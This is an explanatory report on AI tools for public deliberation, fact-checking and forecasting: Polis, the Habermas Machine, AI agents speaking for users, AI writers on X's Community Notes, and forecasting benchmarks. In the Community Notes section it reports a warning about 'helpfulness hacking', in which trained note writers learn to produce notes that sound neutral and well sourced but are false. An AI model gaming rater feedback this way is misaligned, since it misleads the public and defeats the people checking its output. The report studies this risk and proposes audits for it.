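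Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compresses this table into a map on which people who vote alike appear close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. This doesn't require data on anyone's age or party.

It then looks for statements that every group tends to accept. Ranking statements in this way, by whether people who usually disagree both approve of them, is called bridging, and it can give a very different result from counting votes. Suppose 100 residents fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and they vote on two statements about facial recognition:

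| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Total votes | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police should use it wherever they find it useful | 95% | 10% | 78 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Police should delete scans of people they aren't looking for | 70% | 70% | 70 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

The first statement wins on total votes, but the second wins easily on bridging because Polis multiplies the groups' shares, so a low share in any group lowers the product. (The real formula also adjusts for groups in which few people have voted.) A large group therefore can't win by turning out more of its own supporters.

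Participants write every statement in the result. Enríquez and colleagues prefer this approach to having AI write a consensus itself, because it finds agreement that people already had without knowing it. Showing people where they agree may also increase agreement. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which supporters of opposing parties, who tend to overestimate how extreme the other side is, agreed more after seeing accurate information about what others believed.

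Votes carry less information than arguments, though. One resident may reject a statement because it restricts the police too much and another because it restricts them too little, and Polis records the same vote for both. The grouping also depends on who participates and which statements they vote on. The forty hospital interpreters in the earlier example might never appear as a separate group, and then their objection would have no special protection. A statement such as "police should respect privacy" would also get a very high bridging score but wouldn't help the city make a decision.

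Using a language model to summarise the statements brings a further risk. Enríquez and colleagues report that language models under-represent minority views when they summarise many contributions, and that the order in which a model reads the contributions can change the summary.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine works with people's reasons as well as their votes. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who developed an influential theory of public discussion. A group, usually of five people, goes through these steps:

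1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by the opinion that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows members the most promising drafts. The members then rank these themselves, which decides the winner.
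5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system redrafts it in the light of the criticisms, and the members rank the new versions.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The system combines rankings instead of counting first choices because many drafts resemble each other. If three members liked two nearly identical drafts and two members liked a different one, the three could split their votes two to one, leaving their leading draft tied with the other group's. DeepMind chose a method that prevents this kind of vote splitting.

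*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system used Chinchilla, a model far weaker than those of 2026.

One experiment compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, a randomly chosen member served as mediator, with instructions and the promise of a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 percent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summed up the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

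The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and this experiment had no round of criticism. The result suggests that the machine can replace a briefed volunteer, but gives little evidence about whether the machine could replace an experienced mediator who has a whole afternoon with the group. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it needs seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

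Participants preferred the statement redrafted after the round of criticism to the first one in 64 to 68 percent of choices. To test whether people simply liked whichever statement came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the machine never saw the criticisms. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that took the criticisms into account.

People's own views also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, rose by about eight points on average. A split of 80 to 20, for example, counts as 60 points. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. When other participants only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change.

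Those participants didn't talk to each other either, and the study never compared the machine with a live conversation. An exploratory analysis also found that views converged in much the same way in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from having a good mediator of any kind.

The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. On average, minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, as measured by a text-analysis model. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 0.36. People's own views still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The researchers checked whether groups had moved simply because they had seen more statements on the majority's side, and found no sign of it.

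They then ran a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions with 200 people who resembled the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a normal assembly, this one had no expert witnesses or time to gather facts. The machine doesn't check facts, so if a group's opinions are wrong, the group's statement will probably be wrong too.

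### Whether a group should agree

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misunderstanding of Habermas. In his reading, Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but accepted that they might finish without it. The machine always produces a statement, so a group has no way to conclude that its members hold irreconcilable positions. Participants also never defend their arguments to one another, since each writes alone and the software produces the statement from what they write.

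Tessler, Bakker and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, pointing out that a statement can describe several opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. That is possible, but the developers trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and vague wording is often the easiest way to get everyone to endorse something. A city could reduce the problem by adding "we have no common position" to the options that members rank. It could also publish the disagreements that remain, because someone who has to write a rule may learn more from a precise disagreement than from a sentence everyone can accept.

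His complaint that residents don't exchange arguments is harder to answer. Private writing protects shy people from loud ones and lets the system include more people than fit in one room. But it removes the chance that one resident will change another's mind by describing what it was like when the police stopped the wrong person. If residents used the chatbot from the October trial before a real conversation, they would keep that chance, but they would have to meet.

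### Who chooses the design

Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine's design contains political choices which its developers present as neutral. A language model wrote the questions for the experiments from examples the developers supplied, and the developers removed any questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. The examples included whether horoscopes are good for people but, he observes, not the regulation of large technology companies. He accepts that this selection of questions isn't built into the tool, since participants could choose the questions themselves.

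The rule for choosing a winner is more deeply built in. Suppose a system predicts how much each of five residents would like two drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Draft | Predicted scores | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6.6 | 6 |

A rule that maximises the average selects A, and a rule that protects the least satisfied person selects B. DeepMind tried both kinds in an earlier version. Palomo Hernández criticises the average as utilitarian, which is fair for that version, but the 2024 machine combines rankings instead of adding up scores. No rule is neutral, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues treat this as an advantage because an organiser can see the rule and change it, for example to give minorities more weight. But this is an advantage only if the people affected, or their elected representatives, choose the rule and can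 find out what it was.

The predictions are harder to inspect than the rule. The same researchers warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English. The system would then give such a person's ballot equal weight but fill it in wrongly. Members rank the final drafts themselves, but by then the system may have discarded the draft this person would have liked best.

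A Finnish experiment could show which of these uses matters more. In spring 2026 the University of Turku ran a deliberation on AI in university studies. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a design with about 400 students. Some learned about the topic with AI and some without, and some used AI to bring their viewpoints together and some didn't. Comparing the four combinations lets the researchers separate the effect of each use on knowledge, attitudes and trust. Their abstract doesn't report the effects.

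The students' recommendations went to the university's management, which was revising its guidelines on AI. Rannankallio's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* reports that Jäske later advised the university that, if it wants to use the method regularly, it should agree in advance on who will receive the results.

### AI that speaks for absent people

Polis and the Habermas Machine still need people to read and write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent does this for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it thinks it knows enough about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a common statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site combines the rankings to pick a winning statement and updates the result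 whenever something changes. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

By the time of the report the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, and two problems were visible. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical. In the worst case, 36 of the 54 opinions in one discussion began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were no more distinctive when the notes were longer or when the agents came from outside the site, even though outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models. Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that agents fill gaps in their knowledge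 of a user with what the model would produce anyway.

The other problem is that few users check their agents' opinions. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, eight had ever revised one. Even a correction only partly helps, because it changes what the agent will submit in future but not its earlier contributions on related topics, and a more active agent has more of those to fix.

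Low and colleagues also found a trade-off between representing people and being specific, which affects any system for drafting common statements. They compared ten ways of producing a statement. The site's own method did best at producing text that agents recognised as representing their users, but the text was often too general to act on. Asking a single model to be specific produced much more usable text, but whether it still represented people depended on the judge. Two AI models judged each statement against a simple baseline. One preferred the specific version in 26 percent of clear cases and the other in 87 percent, so a city that relied on either judge alone would have had no good reason to be confident in the result.

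Some researchers simulate the public instead of consulting real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares such a simulation with a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, using the same survey and procedure. Its results separate three things that are easy to confuse: whether the simulated discussion looks like deliberation, whether the agents' opinions match the population's, and whether agents change position because of what others say. A lively transcript is therefore no evidence that real citizens would have reached the same conclusions. Simulation might help an organiser rehearse an agenda, but it can't establish what a government's citizens have decided.

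### Losing practice at deliberating

Simulating public deliberation also doesn't teach citizens to deliberate, an objection raised in DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* The organisation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that assemblies are valuable partly because they train people to examine their own views, listen, reason with evidence and put up with conflict. People who stop practising these skills may lose them.

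DemocracyNext objects to only some automation. Participants lose almost no practice when AI transcribes and translates. They lose some when it writes a first summary of the evidence, though that may be worth it when time is short. Having AI make sense of the evidence or run the discussion defeats the purpose. To tell a harmful tool from a helpful one, the organisation proposes taking the tool away and seeing what people can still do. Someone who has trained on an abacus, for example, can do arithmetic without it.

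Almost nobody has tested whether AI help improves how people deliberate after the help ends. The October trial comes closest, because people argued better even though the chatbot had gone before the discussion started, but that discussion took place only minutes later. To find out whether they had learned anything, researchers would have to bring the same people back after a month and have them discuss a new topic without help.

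Whether people lose practice also depends on what they would otherwise have done. A nurse loses practice if she sends an agent to a meeting she would have gone to, but not if she could never have attended. An organiser who offers AI representatives should therefore track whether human attendance falls.

### Who stays away when AI runs the discussion

Most of these experiments paid their participants, whereas real deliberation relies on volunteers. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany how interested they would be in joining various discussions. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. The descriptions were otherwise the same.

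People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, by 0.30 points on a scale where answers typically varied by about two points. They also expected the discussion to be worse, by 0.29 points. The preprint by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch shows that people were especially reluctant to let AI summarise, organise and combine arguments, which researchers tend to consider its most promising uses. They were much less bothered by AI checking facts.

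The average effect is small, but it varies with people's views of AI. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance, while those who worried about it showed the most. This might not matter much in a discussion about parks, but in one about how to govern AI, it could exclude the people whose concerns the rules are meant to address. The remaining participants would then be more favourable to AI than the public, even if they matched it in age, sex and education.

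*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that respondents in the German survey judged only a description, whereas the Habermas Machine experiments tested something AI had actually produced. People may mind AI-assisted deliberation less once they have tried it. But they have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they can try it, so their first impression matters for recruitment.

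To measure how using AI affects who takes part, an organiser could randomly offer invited residents either an AI-assisted session or a human-run one and compare who accepts. Asking everyone beforehand how they feel about AI would let the organiser correct the balance when choosing participants. An imbalance between faculties appeared when the University of Turku invited all its undergraduates to discuss AI and 680 volunteered. According to the university's *Nearly 700 students participated in the Student Compass*, technology and science were among the faculties with slightly too many volunteers, and education was among those with too few.

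### How an organiser would notice failure

Failures like this are easy to miss because a summary that leaves out the interpreters' objection usually reads as well as one that includes it. Participants who like the final statement may not know what is missing.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes several measures for this, though he hasn't yet tested them on a real deliberation. One of them, which he calls erasure, starts from a list of important criticisms. For each criticism, software finds the closest passage in the final statement and scores how similar the two are, from 0 to 1. The erasure score adds up, over all criticisms,

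importance × (1 − similarity)

Suppose one criticism has importance 1 and a close match of 0.9, and another has importance 2 and a poor match of 0.3. The score is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.5. If a redraft raises the second match to 0.8, the score falls to 0.5. The score helps spot gaps among thousands of comments. But this kind of software often rates "police should keep the scans" and "police should not keep the scans" as very similar, so a person still has to read the matches.

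Zaghouani also suggests tracing each clause of a statement back to the comments it is based on. To check a link, the system would remove a comment, regenerate the clause and check whether it changes. Participants could challenge any clause they think misrepresents them, and people from small groups would be allowed more challenges. He recommends human judges for the evaluation, citing a study in which AI judges consistently overrated AI answers.

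Some simpler checks need no new software. An organiser can add a rare but serious objection to the comments and see whether the summary includes it, or rerun the summary with the comments in a different order and see whether it changes. Once the statement is final, the organiser can ask each participant whether it includes their main point, even if the group rejected that point. The organiser should break down the answers by opinion group, because an average can hide a minority that nearly always says no.

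A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is working well. Almost nobody on Habermolt corrected their agent, yet the similarity of the opinions suggests that many agents conveyed little about their users. An organiser would be safer contacting a random sample of participants and reviewing their contributions with them. The organiser should also decide beforehand what result would make them stop using the tool.

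### Have better models made deliberation better?

The feedback loop works only if deliberation improves as the models improve, and nobody seems to have measured directly whether it does. Researchers could test this by running the same procedure on real groups with an older and a newer model and comparing the discussions.

Indirect evidence suggests that the improvement may not come automatically. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that their specially trained Chinchilla system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only received instructions. They expected that training a newer model in the same way would improve the results further, which is plausible, but someone would have to collect the human rankings and repeat the training for each generation.

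More computation didn't obviously help either. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes an automated test of a method like the Habermas Machine's, using a small general model. On one measure, where lower is better, the method scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 when it chose from fifty. No people rated these statements, so this is only weak evidence that extra drafts are of little use unless the system can predict which ones people would prefer.

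The October 2026 trial found a real benefit, but it tested only one recent AI model. Its result of 0.31 compares having that chatbot with having none, so it doesn't show whether next year's model would add more. The trial therefore gives no value for the elasticity between tools and decisions in the earlier model of the race.

Measuring that would be affordable. With about 130 groups in each condition, the trial could reliably detect an effect of around 0.3. The difference between two generations of models is probably smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nine times as many groups, about 1,170 for each model, or roughly 7,000 people in all. Paying them for half an hour each at the trial's rate of $20 an hour would cost about $70,000. Few cities would spend that on comparing chatbots, but for an AI company it would be a very small part of the cost of releasing a model.

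## Using AI to check public claims and forecast events

Claims and forecasts are easier to check than a city's decision about facial recognition, and AI has made more progress with them than with deliberation. On the social network X, AI models already write many of the notes that correct misleading posts.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes began as a pilot on X in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

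This is bridging, but Community Notes doesn't multiply groups' shares as Polis does. It estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters who share its point of view, and counts only the rest. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The formula explains it with four terms:

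- μ is the general average.
- i_u, the rater effect, is how generous this rater tends to be.
- i_n, the note effect, is how well the note does with raters of every outlook.
- f_u × f_n, the viewpoint match, is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all past ratings, and it attributes as much as it can to viewpoint. It has no data on who is on the left or the right, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that a rater's viewpoint number closely follows political ideology in practice. X uses the note effect as the note's helpfulness score and shows the note if the score is above a cut-off.

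Suppose the general average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning ones of +1. Two notes get these ratings:

| Note | Helpful votes from the left | Helpful votes from the right | Total | Viewpoint match (left, right) | Note effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95 of 100 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 37 of 40 | +0.025, −0.025 | 0.425 |

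Viewpoint alone explains the ratings of note A. The formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, so there is nothing left for the note effect to explain. Both sides liked note B, which the formula explains with a note effect of 0.425. With a cut-off of 0.4, X would show B and not A, although A had more helpful votes and a higher percentage of its votes were helpful.

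The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so a note with few ratings can't score far from zero. In June 2026 a note needed at least about ten ratings before X would show it, and about five before the system would label it unhelpful, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

A partisan crowd may be able to block a note in this system, even though it can't get one approved on its own. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused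 this, but the magazine found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

A correct note's score also stays low if one side sincerely rejects it. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites research suggesting that the system may be least effective on polarising topics. AI could become one of those topics.

The notes that do appear seem to be effective and accurate. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after X attached a note, and another in which 97 percent of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines, written before AI writers joined, were entirely accurate.

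### How AI writers learn from human raters

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build an AI writer and connect it to X. X labels the notes these writers produce as AI-generated, and only people can rate notes. Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, had argued for this division because they think people's trust in the system depends on who judges the notes rather than who drafts them.

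A new AI writer has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, such as whether at least 95 percent of its links work. After that, its daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid wasting raters' time, since a writer with a hit rate of 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day and one with 20 percent may submit 500.

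The ratings also train the writers. Li, De and colleagues proposed training a model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, calculating a helpfulness score from those predictions, and rewarding the writer for high scores. They called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. The largest AI writer, called the Community Writer, now uses past ratings at almost every stage:

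1. One model picks posts that seem likely to earn a helpful note.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research the post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what raters found helpful before.
3. Other models reject drafts that resemble recent failures or rest on weak sources.
4. Once a submitted note has three ratings, another model checks the votes every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

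This is a working example of part of the loop, in which people's judgements improve an AI tool and the tool gives an information institution more material to judge. But the training rewards what raters like, which may differ from what is true. Li, De and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. This is a practical concern because AI is generally skilled at persuasion. X could watch for it by sending a random sample of published notes to specialists every month and checking whether the error rate rises as the writers' hit rates improve.

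### Are AI notes as good as human ones?

Li and Bakker of MIT ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human notes. Raters judged 1.12 percent of the AI notes and 4.13 percent of the human notes unhelpful.

Both differences are hard to interpret because the AI notes came late. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI note. Late notes attract fewer ratings, and the median AI note had 22, compared with 51 for the median human note. With fewer ratings, some good AI notes probably failed, and some bad ones may have avoided rejection.

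To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher than human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. X would have shown 2.40 percent of the AI notes and 1.89 percent of the human notes, which isn't a significant difference.

They also report that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage was very uneven. In a version of their analysis that sorts raters into three groups, AI notes led by about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but by only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The smaller figure matters more because a note has to satisfy both sides.

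The AI writer was strongest on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Raters were also more likely to complain that its notes weren't needed, often because it had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US think tank R Street Institute, seems to contradict these results, largely because it made a different comparison. It studied all 24 AI accounts that wrote notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0 percent of their notes but only 8.9 percent of human notes. R Street compared all AI notes with all human notes, whereas Li and Bakker looked at posts their AI writer had chosen from those users had flagged. On those posts, human notes did twice as well as human notes in general. Much of the AI advantage in R Street's figures may therefore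 come from writing about posts that people already wanted a note on.

Miller and colleagues make the largest claim, crediting AI writers with supporting an 86.0 percent rise in the number of notes X shows each day. They work at SpaceXAI, which runs both Community Notes and the Community Writer. The figure compares all notes, human and AI, before the first AI writer joined and a year later, so it also includes the effect of anything else that changed that year.

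As a rough check, another of their figures shows that 42 percent of posts with a published note in June 2026 had no note proposed by a human. If nobody would have written about those posts without AI, then AI raised the number of posts with a published note by 0.42/0.58, or 72 percent. The true figure is lower if volunteers held back because an AI note was already there, and Miller and colleagues think that some did. R Street saw no clear fall in human note-writing up to March, but AI wrote only about an eighth of notes that month, whereas the Community Writer alone wrote 41 percent by June.

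Li and Bakker aren't neutral either, since they built the writer they tested and had co-written the earlier proposal with X's staff. But X publishes the notes, ratings and algorithm, so sceptics can repeat most of these calculations.

### Too few people to rate the notes

More notes help only if people rate them, and raters are scarce. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, too few for X to show them. Writing notes faster doesn't fix this shortage. Among notes that got a verdict in R Street's data, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. That difference could easily be chance, and either wait is long enough for a false post to do most of its damage.

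AI writers get more published notes than human writers from the same number of ratings. R Street calculates that X published one AI note for every 304 ratings and one human note for every 908. This advantage can't last indefinitely, because AI writers presumably started with the easier posts. Li, De and colleagues also warn that volunteers might stop rating once AI writes most of the notes, which would eliminate the advantage.

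The shortage most affects claims that are hard to check. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites a finding that people are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research and refute. A volunteer can see in a minute that a photo comes from a different war, but might have to read a hundred pages of technical documentation to judge a company's statement that its new model passed a safety test. Community Notes is therefore likely to be weakest on the claims that matter most for AI policy.

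In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes to get more from each volunteer. People suggest changes to an AI draft, and the model then revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of such notes. The suggestions made notes more helpful, especially when an experienced contributor challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and a major reason was again that too few people took part. Collaborative Notes also tended to cover posts with no other notes, so the lower rate may partly reflect harder or less visible posts.

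Li, De and colleagues suggest helping raters directly. For example, one AI model could argue against a note and another could argue for it while a person judges the argument. This could help raters assess difficult claims faster. It would work badly if both models were missing the same information, because neither would raise objections that depended on it.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasts are harder to write than notes about past events, but easier to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) includes an example in which a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance and it happens, which scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it hadn't happened, the score would have been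 0.64. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 70 percent, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates to 90 percent can expect 0.25, no better than saying 50 percent.

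The second term depends only on the question, so a score of 0.15 may be poor on easy questions and excellent on hard ones. A fair comparison requires forecasts on many of the same questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who work for the company that runs the Foresight Arena benchmark, calculate that reliably detecting an advantage of 0.02 over a prediction market takes about 350 questions.

### How well AI models forecast

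People's expectations of AI forecasting are still based on early results. ForecastBench is a running test of AI forecasting in which lower scores are better. In 2024, the best language models scored about 0.122 when they could see a human crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. In another early test, on the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecasts of twelve models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people, but the test had only 31 questions, far too few to detect a small difference.

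Models have improved much since then, so these rankings are a poor guide to today's models. A more recent test, Tao, Li and Fan's *ForecastGym* (2026), uses 150 questions from two prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. Every two days from 14 September 2026, the researchers saved the pages that four search services returned for each question. Once the events were over, they gave models the saved pages in order and asked for a forecast at each stage.

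On the final forecasts for the 144 questions that could be scored, five models got scores between 0.208 and 0.244, while the market got 0.176. The test left out the strongest models available by November and compared the models with a market instead of superforecasters, so it can't show how AI now compares with the best human forecasters. Traders could also use information that wasn't in the saved pages.

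Lack of information seems to have mattered more than bad reasoning. Without search results, every model did worse than always guessing 50 percent. In cases where the models trailed the market badly, an AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts the models hadn't seen as to facts they had misread. Some of the misreadings were still serious. For example, the models had read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships a week, but three of them put the chance of more than 225 passing through in a week at 43 to 60 percent, compared with the market's 6 percent.

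Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, while switching among the four main models moved the score by at most 0.027. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got the best AI score, but its lead over the next three was small enough to be due to chance. An office that wants better forecasts may therefore gain more from better sources than from a newer model. That is a problem for a loop that relies on better AI to produce better tools.

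*ForecastGym* also shows that tests of AI forecasting can easily give misleading results. The researchers repeated their searches after the events, telling the search services to return only older pages. For up to 92 percent of questions, the results still nearly revealed the answer, for instance because a website had replaced a match preview with the final score but kept the old date. With one service's results, a model's score fell to 0.080, far better than the market's. Anyone who reads that an AI system beats experts should first check whether it made its forecasts before the events.

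### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A ministry might hope to do better by asking several models and trusting the answer they share. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models picked the same most likely result in 92 percent of matches. None beat the betting market, although the best came very close, at 0.471 against 0.469. (These scores add up errors on a win, a draw and a loss, so they aren't comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions.)

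The four models often made the same wrong pick. The least accurate one was wrong on 36 matches, and the four disagreed on only eight, so they all made the same wrong pick on at least 28. For example, all four picked Brazil to beat Norway, but Norway won.

Some of this agreement is harmless, since good forecasters should usually pick the same favourite. But the four models also searched the web, where they could find the same betting odds, and their probabilities followed those odds almost exactly. Their agreement therefore came partly from the shared odds rather than from four independent forecasts.

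But models also make similar errors when they can't search. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 only the text of 3,000 prediction-market questions. The models tended to have large errors on the same questions. The correlation was 0.42 for older events, which the models might remember from training, and 0.62 for later events, most of which they had to predict.

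Averaging helps when errors are independent, because some are too high and others too low. If n forecasters are equally good and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

| Correlation between errors | 4 models are worth | 100 models are worth |
|---|---|---|
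| 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.62 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The last row is only an illustration. Li, Li and Cong correlated squared errors, which are also large for every forecaster when an event is a surprise, so 0.62 probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. But the *ForecastGym* results point the same way. The average of its models was no better than the best single model, and mixing the models' forecasts with the market price did worse than the price alone.

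Using different evidence may make forecasts more independent than using different models. In *ForecastGym*, about four out of five web pages came from only one of the four search services. A ministry could give each model a different set of sources, or ask people who know things that aren't online, such as engineers who install AI chips. It could also record every forecast and calculate how correlated the models' errors are, so that it doesn't pay for a fifth model that nearly always makes the same errors as the first four.

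The same problem affects fact-checking. If one model writes most notes and similar models help people rate them, an error that all the models make could pass every check.

### Proposals for wider tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending such tools to most of what people read. Its ideas for collective epistemics, meaning how a society works out what to believe, are proposals with some early prototypes:

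- "Community notes for everything" would show notes on misleading content anywhere on the internet.
- Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that persuade by misleading or that misrepresent a source.
- Reliability tracking would score public figures and companies on whether their past claims were true, their predictions came true and they kept their promises.
- Tests of AI models' honesty would include asking the same question with the names swapped, to see whether a model favours its own developer.
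- Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back to the original data.

A second group of designs is for strategic awareness. With these tools, anyone could get a forecast as easily as they now search the web. They could also explore the possible consequences of a decision, or get a professional-quality analysis of public information about what a government or company is doing.

Reliability tracking has the most obvious use in AI policy. A regulator deciding whether to accept a company's promise to test its next model could look up how many earlier promises the company had kept. Forethought thinks the technology is more or less feasible now and estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Writing a note on a short post might cost 1 to 10 cents. Rhetoric highlighting costs more because software might have to check each sentence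 several times. Highlighting an hour's reading could use 3 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, and cost between a dollar and hundreds of dollars.

Forethought expects the social problems to be harder. People with bad records would attack the ratings, set up rival ones or sue. Speakers might delete old statements or say only safe, boring things, so the tool would have to track deletions and give credit for interesting claims. It also matters who would own the tool, since an AI company could end up scoring its own promises.

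Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026), in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, hope that such tools could lead to an equilibrium that rewards honesty. This assumes that good reasoning reinforces itself. But readers would have to prefer a source that proves them wrong to one that flatters them. Community Notes gives only limited evidence that they would, because its volunteers chose to take part and its notes appear whether or not readers want them.

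The design for notes everywhere would also weaken the safeguard that Li, De and colleagues consider essential. An AI model would predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful, and the system could show those notes before enough people had rated them. This would get around the shortage of raters, but publication would depend on a prediction that people corrected afterwards. A cautious operator could still send a random sample of notes to human raters before publication, and end early publication in any subject where the predictions were often wrong.

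### Has a note or forecast changed a decision about AI?

None of these studies shows that a note or an AI forecast influenced a decision about how to govern AI. The best evidence of changed behaviour concerns ordinary users, who share a post less once it has a note, rather than legislators or regulators.

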